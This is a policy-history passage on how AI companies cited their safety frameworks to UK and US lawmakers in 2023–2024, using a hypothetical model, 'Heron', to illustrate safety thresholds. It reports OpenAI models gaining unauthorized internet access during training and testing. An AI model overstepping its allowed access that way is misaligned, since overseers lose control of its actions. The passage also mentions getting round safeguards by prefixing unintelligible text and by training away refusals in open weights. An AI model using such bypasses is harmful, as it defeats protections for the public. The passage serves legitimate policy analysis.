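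The eighth forum, on 6 December, covered severe risks. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists 17 speakers, including Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Mądry for OpenAI. Nobody spoke for Google or Google DeepMind. Schumer began by giving each speaker 30 seconds to estimate the probability that advanced AI would lead to doom. Russell, who was there, said that the people who answered zero were almost exactly the ones with a financial interest in AI.

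In his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), Kaplan called RSPs a "prototype and test case for potential downstream regulation". He said Anthropic would share what it learned with policymakers, but he did not ask the senators to pass any legislation. Amodei had asked them for mandatory tests less than five months earlier.

In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) told the senators that OpenAI's coming framework would contain thresholds that triggered changes in security, development and deployment, but he did not say what the thresholds were. The statement did not ask for a law either, or mention the licences that Altman had proposed in May.

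The speakers also discussed whether warnings about AI were an attempt at regulatory capture, and attendees told Miller that the group quickly rejected the idea. The two companies' written statements gave the idea little support, since neither proposed a rule that could keep competitors out, but they also contained very little that the senators could put in a bill.

In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) said that Congress must "create and enforce guardrails" to prevent a race to the bottom. He did not say whether those guardrails should be modeled on the companies' policies. The forums' hosts expected Senate committees to start drafting legislation in the following months.

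### OpenAI's thresholds

Twelve days later, OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework, and senators could read its thresholds. The company also gave evidence to the House of Lords inquiry that December.

OpenAI (2023) scored each model before and after adding safeguards. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model scored "medium" if it gave experts meaningfully better help with a known threat. It scored "high" if it gave such help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, or enabled an expert to develop a new threat. It scored "critical" if it could help anyone, even without training, create a known threat.

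OpenAI called these levels speculative and expected to refine them. The chief executive, or someone he chose, could also make decisions without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group.

The cybersecurity scale worked differently. A model scored "medium" if it made attackers much more productive, for example by more than halving the time they needed. To score "high", it had to develop valuable attacks on well-defended targets without human help, or carry out a whole operation by itself from a detailed strategy. Heron coaches amateurs through an attack but cannot do either of those things. It would probably have scored "medium" even without safeguards, so OpenAI's rules would have allowed its release.

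Under Anthropic's policy, Heron would probably reach level 3, because it raised the number of successful volunteers from one to seven, a substantial increase in risk. If such an attack could kill thousands of people, Northgate could not release Heron until expert red teamers had failed to break its safeguards. To combine the best parts of both frameworks, as Amodei had suggested, a government would first have had to decide whether Heron was dangerous.

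## Evidence to the House of Lords inquiry on large language models, 2023–2024

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened an inquiry into large language models on 7 July 2023 and published its report on 2 February 2024, according to the document list in UK Parliament's *Large language models*. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks between those dates, but the committee heard little about either. Anthropic, which had the only published framework when the hearings ended in November, gave no evidence. OpenAI submitted written evidence about a framework it had not finished, and Google DeepMind did not have one yet.

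### What the committee asked

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, chaired by the Conservative peer Baroness Stowell of Beeston, wanted to know what Britain should do about large language models over the next one to three years. Its call for evidence asked what the greatest risks were, whether the models needed rules of their own, and at what stage of a model's life the government could most usefully step in. The call appears in the inquiry's final report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024).

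The last question exposed a gap in British policy. In March 2023, the government had decided to leave AI to the country's roughly 90 existing regulators. A medicines regulator could deal with AI in hospitals and a financial regulator with AI in banks, but none was responsible for checking a general-purpose model before its release.

The UK Parliament set a deadline of 5 September 2023 for written evidence, two weeks before Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), so companies that met the deadline could describe only their current practices or plans. The Lords committee heard 41 witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence. Its witnesses included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, but not Anthropic. Although the RSP was available online, members could not ask Anthropic at a hearing who would decide whether a safeguard was good enough.

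### OpenAI misses its hearing

OpenAI was due to appear on 21 November alongside Google DeepMind and Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. Four days earlier, OpenAI's board had fired Altman, and most of the staff had since threatened to leave. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records Stowell telling viewers that nobody from OpenAI was available, "for reasons that I think are apparent to all of us". She expected the company to honor its commitment to give evidence. OpenAI announced Altman's return within a day.

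*Large language models* (2023), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's notice for the session, lists the topics members planned to raise with the AI companies, including catastrophic risk, early warning signs and options for regulation. OpenAI answered questions on these subjects in writing two weeks later, when nobody could follow up. Stowell had also wanted to ask whether OpenAI would carry out its reported threat to leave the European Union. Altman had withdrawn that threat in May, but OpenAI's written answers did not mention it.

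### OpenAI's written answers

In its five-page *written evidence (LLM0113)* of 5 December 2023, OpenAI told the committee that a new team would develop a Preparedness Framework explaining how the company evaluated and monitored its frontier models and who oversaw the work. OpenAI published the framework 13 days later, after the last hearing but in time for the committee to read it.

The committee asked how credible a catastrophe was, and whether there were credible warning indicators for the next generation of models. OpenAI answered neither question directly. It wrote that it took the full range of risks seriously and that scientific measurements of frontier risk were "still nascent". This implies that there were no reliable indicators, but saying so plainly would have helped the committee more.

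When asked what regulation should look like, OpenAI said it was essential to develop rules that encouraged safety and still let people enjoy AI's benefits. It supported policy efforts on red teaming by independent experts and on better measurement, which would help policymakers "determine which systems should be subject to heightened safety obligations". OpenAI did not say what those obligations should be.

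In June, OpenAI had given the US Commerce Department rather different advice.

| | To the Commerce Department, June 2023 | To the House of Lords, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for future, more capable models | Supported | Not mentioned |
| Registration of large training runs | Suggested as a possibility | Not mentioned |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | "Exploring and building" them | "Exploring and building" them, with a framework to follow |
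| Outside assessment | "May be increasingly valuable" | Important, and should inform OpenAI's decisions "at least in part" |

OpenAI had become firmer about outside assessment but had stopped mentioning licences. Mądry's statement to the Senate forum the next day did not mention them either.

OpenAI may have left licensing out of its evidence because Altman had proposed an American agency and the British government had already decided against a new AI regulator, so Britain had nobody to issue a licence. But the committee had asked an open question about what regulation should look like, and OpenAI could have recommended a licensing body. Members would have recognized the idea, since their report cites a July Bloomberg article on OpenAI's support for licences.

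Suppose independent red teamers tell Northgate that six of thirty volunteers got past Heron's safeguards. A government agency could block the model's release under the licensing plan. Under the approach OpenAI described to the Lords, Northgate would consider the finding but still decide for itself whether to release the model.

### Google DeepMind on testing and regulation

Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind and a professor at Cambridge, appeared before the committee on 21 November. He described the company's current practices. Google DeepMind had told the British government in October that it was exploring a framework, but Ghahramani did not mention this.

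Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie said that medicine has agreed-upon terms and indicators for assessing risk, while AI seemed to have none. She asked how quickly companies and governments should agree on safety standards. Ghahramani said that Google DeepMind used both internal and external red teaming. He also thought it "incredibly valuable" for a third party to assess models, and gave the AI Safety Institute as an example. The British government had launched the institute that month and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ghahramani hoped it would start operating quickly.

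Fraser then asked whether anyone could have enough confidence in companies' own tests before release. Ghahramani replied that companies have to keep working on safety after release, and pointed out that people ask Google Search how to make a bomb. That is true, but legislators can't judge from it how far to trust the earlier tests. Google can also change its search results the day after it finds a problem, but Google and Google DeepMind warned in joint written evidence, which the committee quotes, that with openly available models "the proliferation of capabilities is irreversible".

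Ghahramani told Lord Hall of Birkenhead that AI was too important to leave unregulated or to regulate badly. Like Google in its June comment to the Commerce Department, he favored rules for each industry, with lighter ones for entertainment, where the risks are smaller. He noted that existing laws covered many misuses, although AI might let criminals commit them on a larger scale.

Hall also asked about transparency. Ghahramani said that knowing all of a model's hundreds of billions of parameters would not reveal how it affected users. He thought regulators should care more about the finished product, including its safeguards. He was right that a list of parameters would teach a regulator very little, but a regulator can also learn about a model by testing what it can do. The framework that Google DeepMind published six months later starts with a model's dangerous capabilities, whichever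 industry uses the model.

Ghahramani did not ask for a legal duty to test models before release. No member asked him directly whether there should be one.

### Aleph Alpha's case against regulating general models

Jonas Andrulis, Aleph Alpha's founder and chief executive, objected to the EU's plan to regulate general-purpose models regardless of how they are used. He said that training a model to behave a particular way can drastically limit what it can do for other customers. Some of his customers were in entertainment, where it made no difference if a model was rude or got a fact wrong. He wanted every risk assessment to cover the application. He also worried that Europe, already behind the United States and China, was putting energy into compliance that it needed for innovation.

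Andrulis accepted that fields such as medical devices need a lot of regulation, and he criticized AI suppliers whose customers cannot see how the technology works. He also admitted that models had surprised some of the best AI researchers and might do so again.

This admission weakens his main argument, because a regulator cannot list the dangerous applications of a model whose abilities nobody can predict. Rules for each application would also leave the same gap as Google's June plan, because no industry regulator oversees someone who uses Heron to attack a waterworks.

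Aleph Alpha developed general-purpose models itself, so it had a commercial reason to want the rules to apply to the models' users. Its argument is still a good one for insults and factual errors, which matter more in some products than in others.

### Could developers assess themselves?

Russell, who had testified beside Amodei in July, told the committee that the nuclear industry has to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, and that developers of large language models could not do this. He said it was easy to get around a model's safeguards by putting unintelligible text in front of a harmful question. He thought developers should design safe systems from the start instead of trying to make finished ones safe.

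His criticism applies to Northgate, which added a filter to Heron only after the model had failed a test. Suppose that the filter had worked perfectly and none of the thirty volunteers had succeeded. The highest success rate, *p*, that would still give a 5 percent chance of this result is:

(1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.095

Northgate could therefore be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 1 in 10 such people would succeed. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 volunteers, and all of them would have to fail. No company could run that experiment, so a nuclear standard of proof would require a different kind of evidence, probably based on how the system works.

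Adriano Koshiyama, co-chief executive of the audit firm Holistic AI, was more hopeful about self-assessment. He suggested that the AI industry could learn from finance, where companies regularly assess themselves against clear benchmarks. But he expected that agreeing on a pass rate for AI safety tests would be hard, particularly if developers had the skills to build safeguards while the businesses using their models bore most of the consequences of failure.

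Koshiyama's firm sells audits, so it would benefit from clear standards. But the finance example also shows that AI lacked such standards, since Northgate had to invent its own benchmarks of five and two. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that AI did not yet have tests equivalent to even the first stage of a drug trial.

### The committee's findings on catastrophe and testing

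The committee defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage, following Britain's National Risk Register. It thought large language models were unlikely to cause one within three years but could not rule it out. McLean confirmed that there were no agreed warning indicators, and the committee quoted OpenAI's remark that the science was nascent. It called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute to publish a set of indicators as an immediate priority.

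The committee's financial threshold for a catastrophe was about a tenth of the one Anthropic and OpenAI used. A cyberattack that cost £20 billion and killed nobody would meet the committee's definition but fall below the hundreds of billions of dollars in the companies' frameworks. Before copying either framework into law, Britain would have had to decide which definition to use.

The committee's most important recommendation for developers was mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models. Companies would share the results with the government, which would have the power to enforce safety recommendations, suspend a release, recall a model or order websites to take it down. The AI Safety Institute would develop the tests with industry, regulators and civil society. It would also decide which models to cover, using a mix of measures such as size, computing power, cost and capability.

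The committee thought it would be naïve to rely on voluntary agreements. In June 2023, the prime minister had announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early access to their models. Five months later, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive who had led the company when it made that promise. The committee cited this as proof that the leaders a government makes deals with "can change overnight", and warned that their successors might think differently. It also noted that Britain had no testing agreements with Chinese companies and no clear power to stop a company that ignored its advice.

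The committee counted Google's written evidence and OpenAI's earlier support for licences among technology companies' calls for further action on testing. Its recommendation went well beyond what OpenAI wrote in December or Ghahramani said at the hearing, and was closer to the tests that Amodei had asked the US Senate to require.

Under the committee's plan, Northgate would have to tell the government about both the seven successes without safeguards and the six with them. It is less certain that the government could then stop the launch. The committee wanted the powers to apply "in the event of a credible threat to public safety", but did not make clear whether this condition covered suspensions as well as recalls. Officials could delay the launch while they found out whether Heron was a threat, unless the condition covered suspensions, in which case they would have to show that it was a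 threat first.

The committee also advised against extensive new legislation aimed only at large language models, because the technology was too new and the risk of stifling innovation too great. The testing plan would have needed at least a short law, because officials cannot suspend a release without legal authority. The two recommendations are compatible, but the advice against extensive legislation gave the government an easy reason to delay the testing plan.

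### Regulatory capture and the focus on safety

The committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing". It thought capture could come from lobbying, from groupthink, or from officials who lacked technical knowledge and relied on a small circle of private experts. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, warned that speculative claims about risk might help large AI businesses form a "government-protected cartel". The firm invests in AI start-ups, which would benefit from lighter rules. The committee recognized that developers of both open and closed models sought rules that suited them.

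It recommended that the government measure how new standards affect competition, publish proposed standards for consultation and give officials more technical training. It also recommended that the government red team its own policies by having people look for flaws in the reasoning behind them, much as testers look for flaws in a model.

The committee questioned Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Safety Institute, about his investments in AI companies. He had agreed to measures that included selling his personal holdings in companies building foundation models. The committee was reassured by how seriously the government took conflicts of interest, and found no suggestion that his investments had influenced policy. It still wanted the government to publish more about such measures, and to confirm within six months of an appointment that the measures were complete.

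The committee also thought the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". It wanted more support for British AI businesses and faster action on crimes that AI was already making easier, such as fraud, hacking and the production of child abuse images. It considered fears of human extinction exaggerated, and was even more worried about developers' use of copyrighted work.

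Most of the crimes on that list fall outside the companies' safety frameworks, which cover only extreme harms. If Britain had written every published framework into law in February 2024, it would still have done very little about the committee's most urgent concerns.

### The government's reply

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, replied in a letter dated 17 April 2024. In the attached response, Donelan (2024) agreed that every country would eventually need legislation and that some binding requirements should apply to the developers of the most capable models. But she said the government would not "rush to regulate" before it understood the risks and possible remedies. She agreed with the committee that it was too early for a law aimed only at large language models, and did not commit to mandatory tests.

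The government was more critical of the existing rules on liability. Its early findings suggested that a business using AI could be responsible for risks that arose when someone else trained the model, even though the business could neither fully understand nor fix them. If a flaw from Heron's training made a bank's loan software treat some customers unfairly, the bank might have to answer for it, although only Northgate could have prevented it. Altman had told US senators that responsibility should follow control, and on that principle Northgate should answer for the flaw.

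Donelan pointed out that the AI Safety Institute required its research staff to declare conflicts of interest. In her covering letter, she also cited support from Google DeepMind and OpenAI as a sign that the government's approach was succeeding. The committee had just warned her about regulatory capture, so this was unlikely to reassure its members.

Donelan promised an update on new responsibilities for developers by the end of the year, but her party lost the general election in July.

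### The bill that Labour promised

The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, exactly a year after Ghahramani gave evidence. Hansard recorded the debate as *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). Stowell repeated the call for mandatory tests but asked the new Labour government to apply them only to the largest and riskiest models. She now thought the greatest danger was that Britain would miss AI's opportunities. Lord Strasburger was more worried about the pace of development, and said nobody except possibly the EU had made a meaningful attempt to regulate it.

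Lord Vallance, the science minister, promised binding requirements for "the handful of companies developing the most advanced AI models". He said the legislation would build on companies' voluntary commitments at Bletchley Park and at a later summit in Seoul, and would give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. But on mandatory safety testing, he said, according to Hansard, that the voluntary model "is the correct one".

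He may have meant that the law would require something other than testing, such as publishing a safety framework, but he did not say so. He had some evidence that voluntary testing worked. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all given the institute access to models before release, and that week it had published a detailed report on its tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Still, a company could withdraw that access at any time, and voluntary promises were open to dispute. In 2025, for example, lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over its Gemini 2.5 Pro safety report, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

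By early December 2026, Britain still had no dedicated AI law, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill that September. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had indicated that international principles should come first. The Lords committee had also supported international cooperation, but warned in February 2024 that the government must not delay action at home while waiting for other countries to agree.

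## 2024: frameworks cited to US agencies and senators

By the start of 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks, and Google DeepMind was still preparing one. OpenAI soon cited its framework to a US agency and to senators, while Anthropic used its own to argue that companies should not be left to test themselves.

### The comments on open-weight models

President Biden's executive order on AI required NTIA to review the risks and benefits of open-weight models. The agency asked for comments in February and received more than 300 (NTIA, 2024). OpenAI and Google both replied on 27 March.

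OpenAI (2024) cited the Preparedness Framework by name and explained its risk levels. It wrote that developers should assess the catastrophic risks of any model costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and add safeguards before release if the risk was high. This recommendation applied whether or not the developer planned to release the weights. OpenAI did not say the law should require these steps.

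OpenAI thought cheaper models should not be held to the same expectation, because the assessment could use up much of a small developer's budget. If it cost $2 million, it would add 1 percent to the cost of a $200 million model but 40 percent to the cost of a $5 million model. That is a good reason to spare small developers, but a model's cost is only a rough guide to its danger. Google noted in its own comment that a small specialized model may be riskier in its field than a large general one.

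Open weights also make safeguards less useful. OpenAI wrote that testers should modify an open model in the ways an attacker might. It added that the developer may be unable to rely on safeguards that an attacker can remove. With its safeguards in place, Heron helped only two of Northgate's thirty volunteers, within the limit. But anyone who downloaded the weights could train away the refusals and run the model without the filter, so the number of volunteers helped would probably return to about seven.

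OpenAI did not conclude that a company in this position must keep its weights private. It suggested that society could first become more resilient, for instance if infrastructure operators got early access to a model and used it to improve their defenses. This could help a water utility, but OpenAI did not say how long Northgate should wait if the utilities were slow to do this.

OpenAI asked the government to help develop better tests, and strongly supported the US AI Safety Institute's "voluntary innovation-friendly" approach. In June 2023, it had told NTIA that it supported licences for future models. It did not mention licences in the new comment, although they could also have covered the release of weights.

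Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) mentioned a safety framework in development for the cybersecurity of frontier models but cited no published one. The framework was much like the design Google DeepMind had described to the British government in October.

Most of Google's evidence came from its current practices. Before releasing Gemma, its family of open-weight models, the company tested whether it could help with weapons of mass destruction or hacking, and whether it could copy itself. The testers fine-tuned the model to bring out its worst behavior and found nothing of concern. Gemma was small enough to run on a laptop, so the result is little evidence of how Google would handle a frontier model that failed such tests.

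Google came closer than OpenAI to proposing a rule. It wrote that the US government had a crucial role in defining acceptable thresholds, particularly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model that crossed one could face extra tests or stronger security requirements. Officials would therefore help set the kind of threshold that Northgate had set for itself. Google also suggested that guidelines could ask developers to offer their most capable models through controlled access for an extended period before releasing the weights.

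But it urged the Commerce Department to be cautious about restricting releases before anyone had agreed on more precise definitions, and warned against relying on compute alone. In the meantime, developers would weigh the risks and benefits themselves.

Google wanted liability to fall on whoever was closest to a product's end use, because a developer cannot check what people do with an open model. Suppose a security firm builds a tool from the weights of Northgate's model Heron, and a customer uses it to attack a waterworks. The firm would usually be liable before Northgate, since it can monitor its customers and Northgate can't. But this rule would give Northgate less reason to withhold the weights, a decision no one else could make. Google also said that developers of open models should have to follow good safety practices.

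That July, NTIA recommended that the government monitor open-weight models and prepare to act if necessary, but not restrict them yet. Both companies had asked for this approach, but many others had too.

### Anthropic's case for outside testers

Two days before the NTIA deadline, Anthropic published *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) on its website. Anthropic wrote that its RSP commits it to release only models that pass its safety tests, but that this kind of testing is insufficient because it relies on decisions by "single, private sector actors".

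Anthropic wanted tests that the public could trust and that applied to every frontier developer. Northgate may test Heron honestly, but the people who drink the city's water have no way to know that, and a rival can skip the tests.

Private firms would do some of the testing, much as accountants audit other companies' books. Anthropic had already hired one such firm, Gryphon Scientific, to build tests. Universities could run their own programs. Governments would run a few tests themselves, mainly for national security, where the knowledge needed may be classified. Anthropic wanted this work to start with dangers such as biological weapons and complex cyberattacks, but it also mentioned election integrity, discrimination and accidents caused by models acting on their own.

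It proposed testing in two stages. Companies would first run a fast, automated test that covered many dangers and preferred false alarms to missed ones. If the test found a possible problem, human experts would examine the model more thoroughly. Suppose that five of 100 models are dangerous, and that the fast test catches all five but also flags a fifth of the safe ones:

models for experts to examine = 5 + (0.2 × 95) = 24

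The fast test saves the experts 76 examinations, but they never see a dangerous model that it misses. Under Anthropic's proposal, companies would run the test on their own systems. Northgate would therefore still be tempted to make the test too easy to pass, unless an outsider chose it and checked the results.

In July 2023, Amodei had asked the Senate to require models to pass tests before release. By March 2024, Anthropic expected that third-party testing would "ultimately" be a legal requirement for wide deployment. It wanted companies to do practice runs first, followed by a small set of compulsory tests where companies had poor incentives to govern themselves and the benefits outweighed the burden. It called this a "minimal viable policy" and warned that regulations are hard to remove once passed. The advice is sensible for detailed tests, but Anthropic gave legislators no date by which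 the practice runs should end.

Anthropic acknowledged that it was not impartial about open-weight models, since it mostly sold closed ones, and that restrictions on open models could help companies like itself. It argued that testers outside the large companies would reduce the danger of regulatory capture. They probably would, provided they did not depend on those companies for most of their income.

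### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May, a few days before an international AI summit in Seoul. It set seven capability thresholds covering autonomy, biological threats, cyberattacks and AI research. A model would reach one of the research thresholds if it could greatly accelerate work at a leading laboratory, for example by making algorithms improve three times as fast.

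The framework makes relatively few firm commitments. When a model triggered an early warning, the company would write a response plan that took into account the test results and the model's intended deployment.

In its framework, Google DeepMind described several levels each of security for model weights and protection against misuse, but had not decided which levels each threshold required. If Northgate had adopted this framework, it would have had to write a plan for Heron after the seventh volunteer succeeded. It could have chosen how much security was enough with the results in hand, when a delayed launch would already be costing it money. Anthropic's first RSP, by contrast, specified the security required for level 3 models before any model had reached that level.

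Google DeepMind also said it was exploring when to alert outside authorities that a model had reached a warning threshold, but did not promise to do so. It described the framework as exploratory and expected to revise it.

There is little record of Google offering this framework to American lawmakers in 2024. The company submitted its NTIA comment seven weeks before the framework was published, and it had no witness at the Senate hearing that September, where a former OpenAI board member cited the framework in a footnote. The closest Google came to offering a model for legislation was its suggestion in March that governments help set thresholds, but it had not yet published a framework to show how that would work.

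### The senators' questions to OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, five months after it introduced its framework. The leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people, resigned that month. In July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests. The company denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

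On 22 July, Brian Schatz and four colleagues sent Altman a letter with twelve questions about safety, security and the treatment of employees (U.S. Senate, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later, and NDTV (2024) reported his main promises. In *AI #76*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a fierce critic of the company, compared Kwon's reply with the senators' questions.

| What the senators asked | What OpenAI replied | Did it answer? |
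|---|---|---|
| Will it keep its promise to spend 20 percent of its computing resources on safety? | Yes, over several years and across the company | Partly |
| Will it stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements? | Yes, unless the agreement binds both sides | Mostly |
| Will it remove other terms that could punish critics, such as limits on selling their shares? | It has never canceled anyone's vested shares | No |
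| Can employees raise concerns, and have any done so about cybersecurity? | They can use an anonymous line; nothing on past concerns | Partly |
| Do independent experts test its systems before release? | Yes | Yes |
| Will it give US agencies its next model before release? | No commitment | No |
| What misuse has it found after release? | It had shut down some hostile accounts | Partly |
| Will it publish assessments of models already in use? | Nothing specific | No |

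OpenAI also cited the Preparedness Framework and the Deployment Safety Board it shared with Microsoft as general evidence of its care about safety, rather than in answer to a particular question. They were most relevant to the senators' questions about outside testing and about how OpenAI would meet its White House commitments. But the senators had asked for documentation of what OpenAI was doing, and the framework mostly describes what OpenAI should do.

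Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had broken the framework when it tested GPT-4o and had not admitted it. He also thought the company's choices were reasonable, since the model was not much more capable than GPT-4. That may be so, but outsiders can't tell whether a company's exceptions are reasonable if it doesn't disclose them.

OpenAI's answer about computing was misleading. In July 2023, it had promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to aligning superintelligence over four years. It had said that many teams would contribute, so Kwon was right that the promise was not to one team. But he said the promise covered safety work across the company, which is much broader than aligning superintelligence. The promise was also for a fixed amount. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and used 1,000 over the next four years, it could keep its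 promise by using 20 units for safety, or 2 percent of the total.

On 1 August, Altman said that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model. The institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August. OpenAI had also endorsed a Senate bill that would establish the institute in law and have it write voluntary standards. Under that bill, the institute could test a model if its developer agreed, but could not stop its release.

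Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote that he was concerned OpenAI's agreements might keep employees from reporting problems to regulators. In an August letter, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, both of Massachusetts, reminded Altman of his 2023 testimony that it was vital for AI companies to test models internally and externally before release.

Schatz and his colleagues had not mentioned the Preparedness Framework, but two years later Representative Greg Casar (2026) used it to question OpenAI. After OpenAI models gained unauthorized internet access during training and testing, he asked what level OpenAI had assigned the models under the framework, who had decided and when, and whether the required safeguards were ready before the tests. He had asked in August 2026 and was writing again because OpenAI had not answered.

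### Former insiders before the Senate

On 17 September 2024, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from four people who had worked inside AI companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists them as Helen Toner, William Saunders, Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris. Toner had served on OpenAI's board until the crisis of November 2023, and Saunders had been a safety researcher there until February 2024. Mitchell had worked at Google and Harris at Meta.

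In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) told the senators that her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, she gave two examples, according to Hendrix's transcript. She said Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. She also said OpenAI had launched GPT-4o the day before a Google event, amid concerns inside the company that it could not fully carry out its safety commitments in time.

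Microsoft had at first denied the story about India, then confirmed that June that it had run the tests without the board's prior review. This is strong evidence about internal rules, because the board was supposed to approve such releases and Microsoft was a partner in the arrangement. The evidence on GPT-4o is weaker, because Toner had left by then and was relying on public reports, which OpenAI disputed.

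Hawley then read out Altman's 2023 claim about independent audits and asked whether it was accurate. Toner said one could describe the company's activities that way. She thought the important questions were how much testing was enough, who decided, and what incentives they had. She said a safety team might join a project at the start or get the finished product a couple of weeks before launch. Northgate could truthfully swear in either case that experts had reviewed Heron, so the senators could not rely on an oath to rule out a very thin review.

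Toner called the idea behind the Preparedness Framework good, but said people had raised concerns about how well OpenAI could comply with it. She also worried about the preparedness team's influence, because OpenAI had moved the team's leader, Mądry, to another job. Mądry had presented the planned framework to senators nine months earlier.

Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, said that OpenAI had pioneered aspects of dangerous-capability testing but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". For long periods, he said, weaknesses in its security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He had resigned because he lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions on its own.

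He also warned that OpenAI's new model, o1, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had reported this days earlier and rated the risk "medium", which allowed the company to release the model under its framework. Because of the framework, senators had a specific danger to discuss, though they still had to trust OpenAI's rating.

Neither witness had seen much of the framework in use. Toner left OpenAI's board a month before the company published it, and Saunders left the company two months after publication. Their first-hand evidence was mostly about earlier safeguards, so it does not prove that the later ones failed, but it suggests that commercial pressure would affect how OpenAI applied any policy it could interpret for itself.

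Harris told the senators that even a sincere company can lose out if it acts alone. He said that when Facebook reduced the number of viral videos in 2018, TikTok filled the gap, and Facebook later brought similar videos back to compete. He wanted laws that said "shall" instead of "may".

AI companies often said the science was too immature for regulation. Toner answered that they kept building and selling more capable systems with the same immature science. She asked Congress to require more disclosure from developers, protect whistleblowers, clarify liability and support outside audits, perhaps with a federal authority to license the auditors. Saunders wanted mandatory third-party testing before and after deployment, with the results shared.

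In a footnote, Toner cited all three of the companies' frameworks as voluntary examples of "if-then commitments", which she considered a helpful basis for oversight that could grow stronger as AI advanced. Her plan would have kept the companies' basic design but made it harder for them to judge their own compliance in private.

No company sent a witness, and there is little record of any company replying directly to the hearing. The day before the hearing, OpenAI had announced that a safety committee of its board, which did not include Altman, would oversee major releases and could delay them. If Northgate had such a committee, its members could hold Heron back after six volunteers got past the safeguards, even if the chief executive wanted to launch. But they would still be directors of a company losing money from the delay, and nobody outside the company could overrule them if they let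 the launch go ahead.

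## Summer 2024: the companies' letters on California's SB 1047

In the summer of 2024, California's legislature was close to passing SB 1047, a bill that would have made safety frameworks compulsory. Anthropic asked for changes to the bill and then cautiously favored it. OpenAI opposed it, and Google expressed concerns.

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill in February. His approach resembled the companies' policies from the start. An earlier outline, SB 294, would have required AI labs to practice "responsible scaling", according to *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, a release from his office.

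### The bill as it stood in July

Anthropic objected to the 3 July text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million, and aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks start at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a company could follow its own framework and still overlook a harm that the bill covered.

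The bill required a developer to write a "safety and security protocol", much like a safety framework, before training such a model. Following the protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. The developer had to specify which tests and results would be sufficient, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Every year, a senior officer had to certify under penalty of perjury that the company was complying.

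Developers would submit the certificates to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, which would also issue guidance they had to consider. The attorney general could sue a developer for breaking the rules even if no one had been harmed. The penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. A court could order a developer to change, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already done harm or was an imminent threat.

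### Anthropic's requests

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, that it did not support the bill but would if legislators made all of its proposed changes.

Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core": frontier developers should have a safety protocol, be honest about it and have an incentive to make it work. It cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework to show that this was practical. It said it had applied the RSP to two major launches and found the burden reasonable for a company that could afford to train a frontier model.

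Anthropic also used its Responsible Scaling Policy to argue that the state should not dictate what a safety protocol contains. The company had spent months drafting the policy, yet the first launch under it uncovered many ambiguities. Anthropic thought officials writing standards for such a young field could easily be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe, and might lock the whole industry into poor practices.

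Its biggest request was therefore to limit enforcement before harm occurred. At that stage, the state could act only if a company failed to write, publish or carry out a protocol, if it made materially false statements about one, or if there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care, the usual legal test for negligence.

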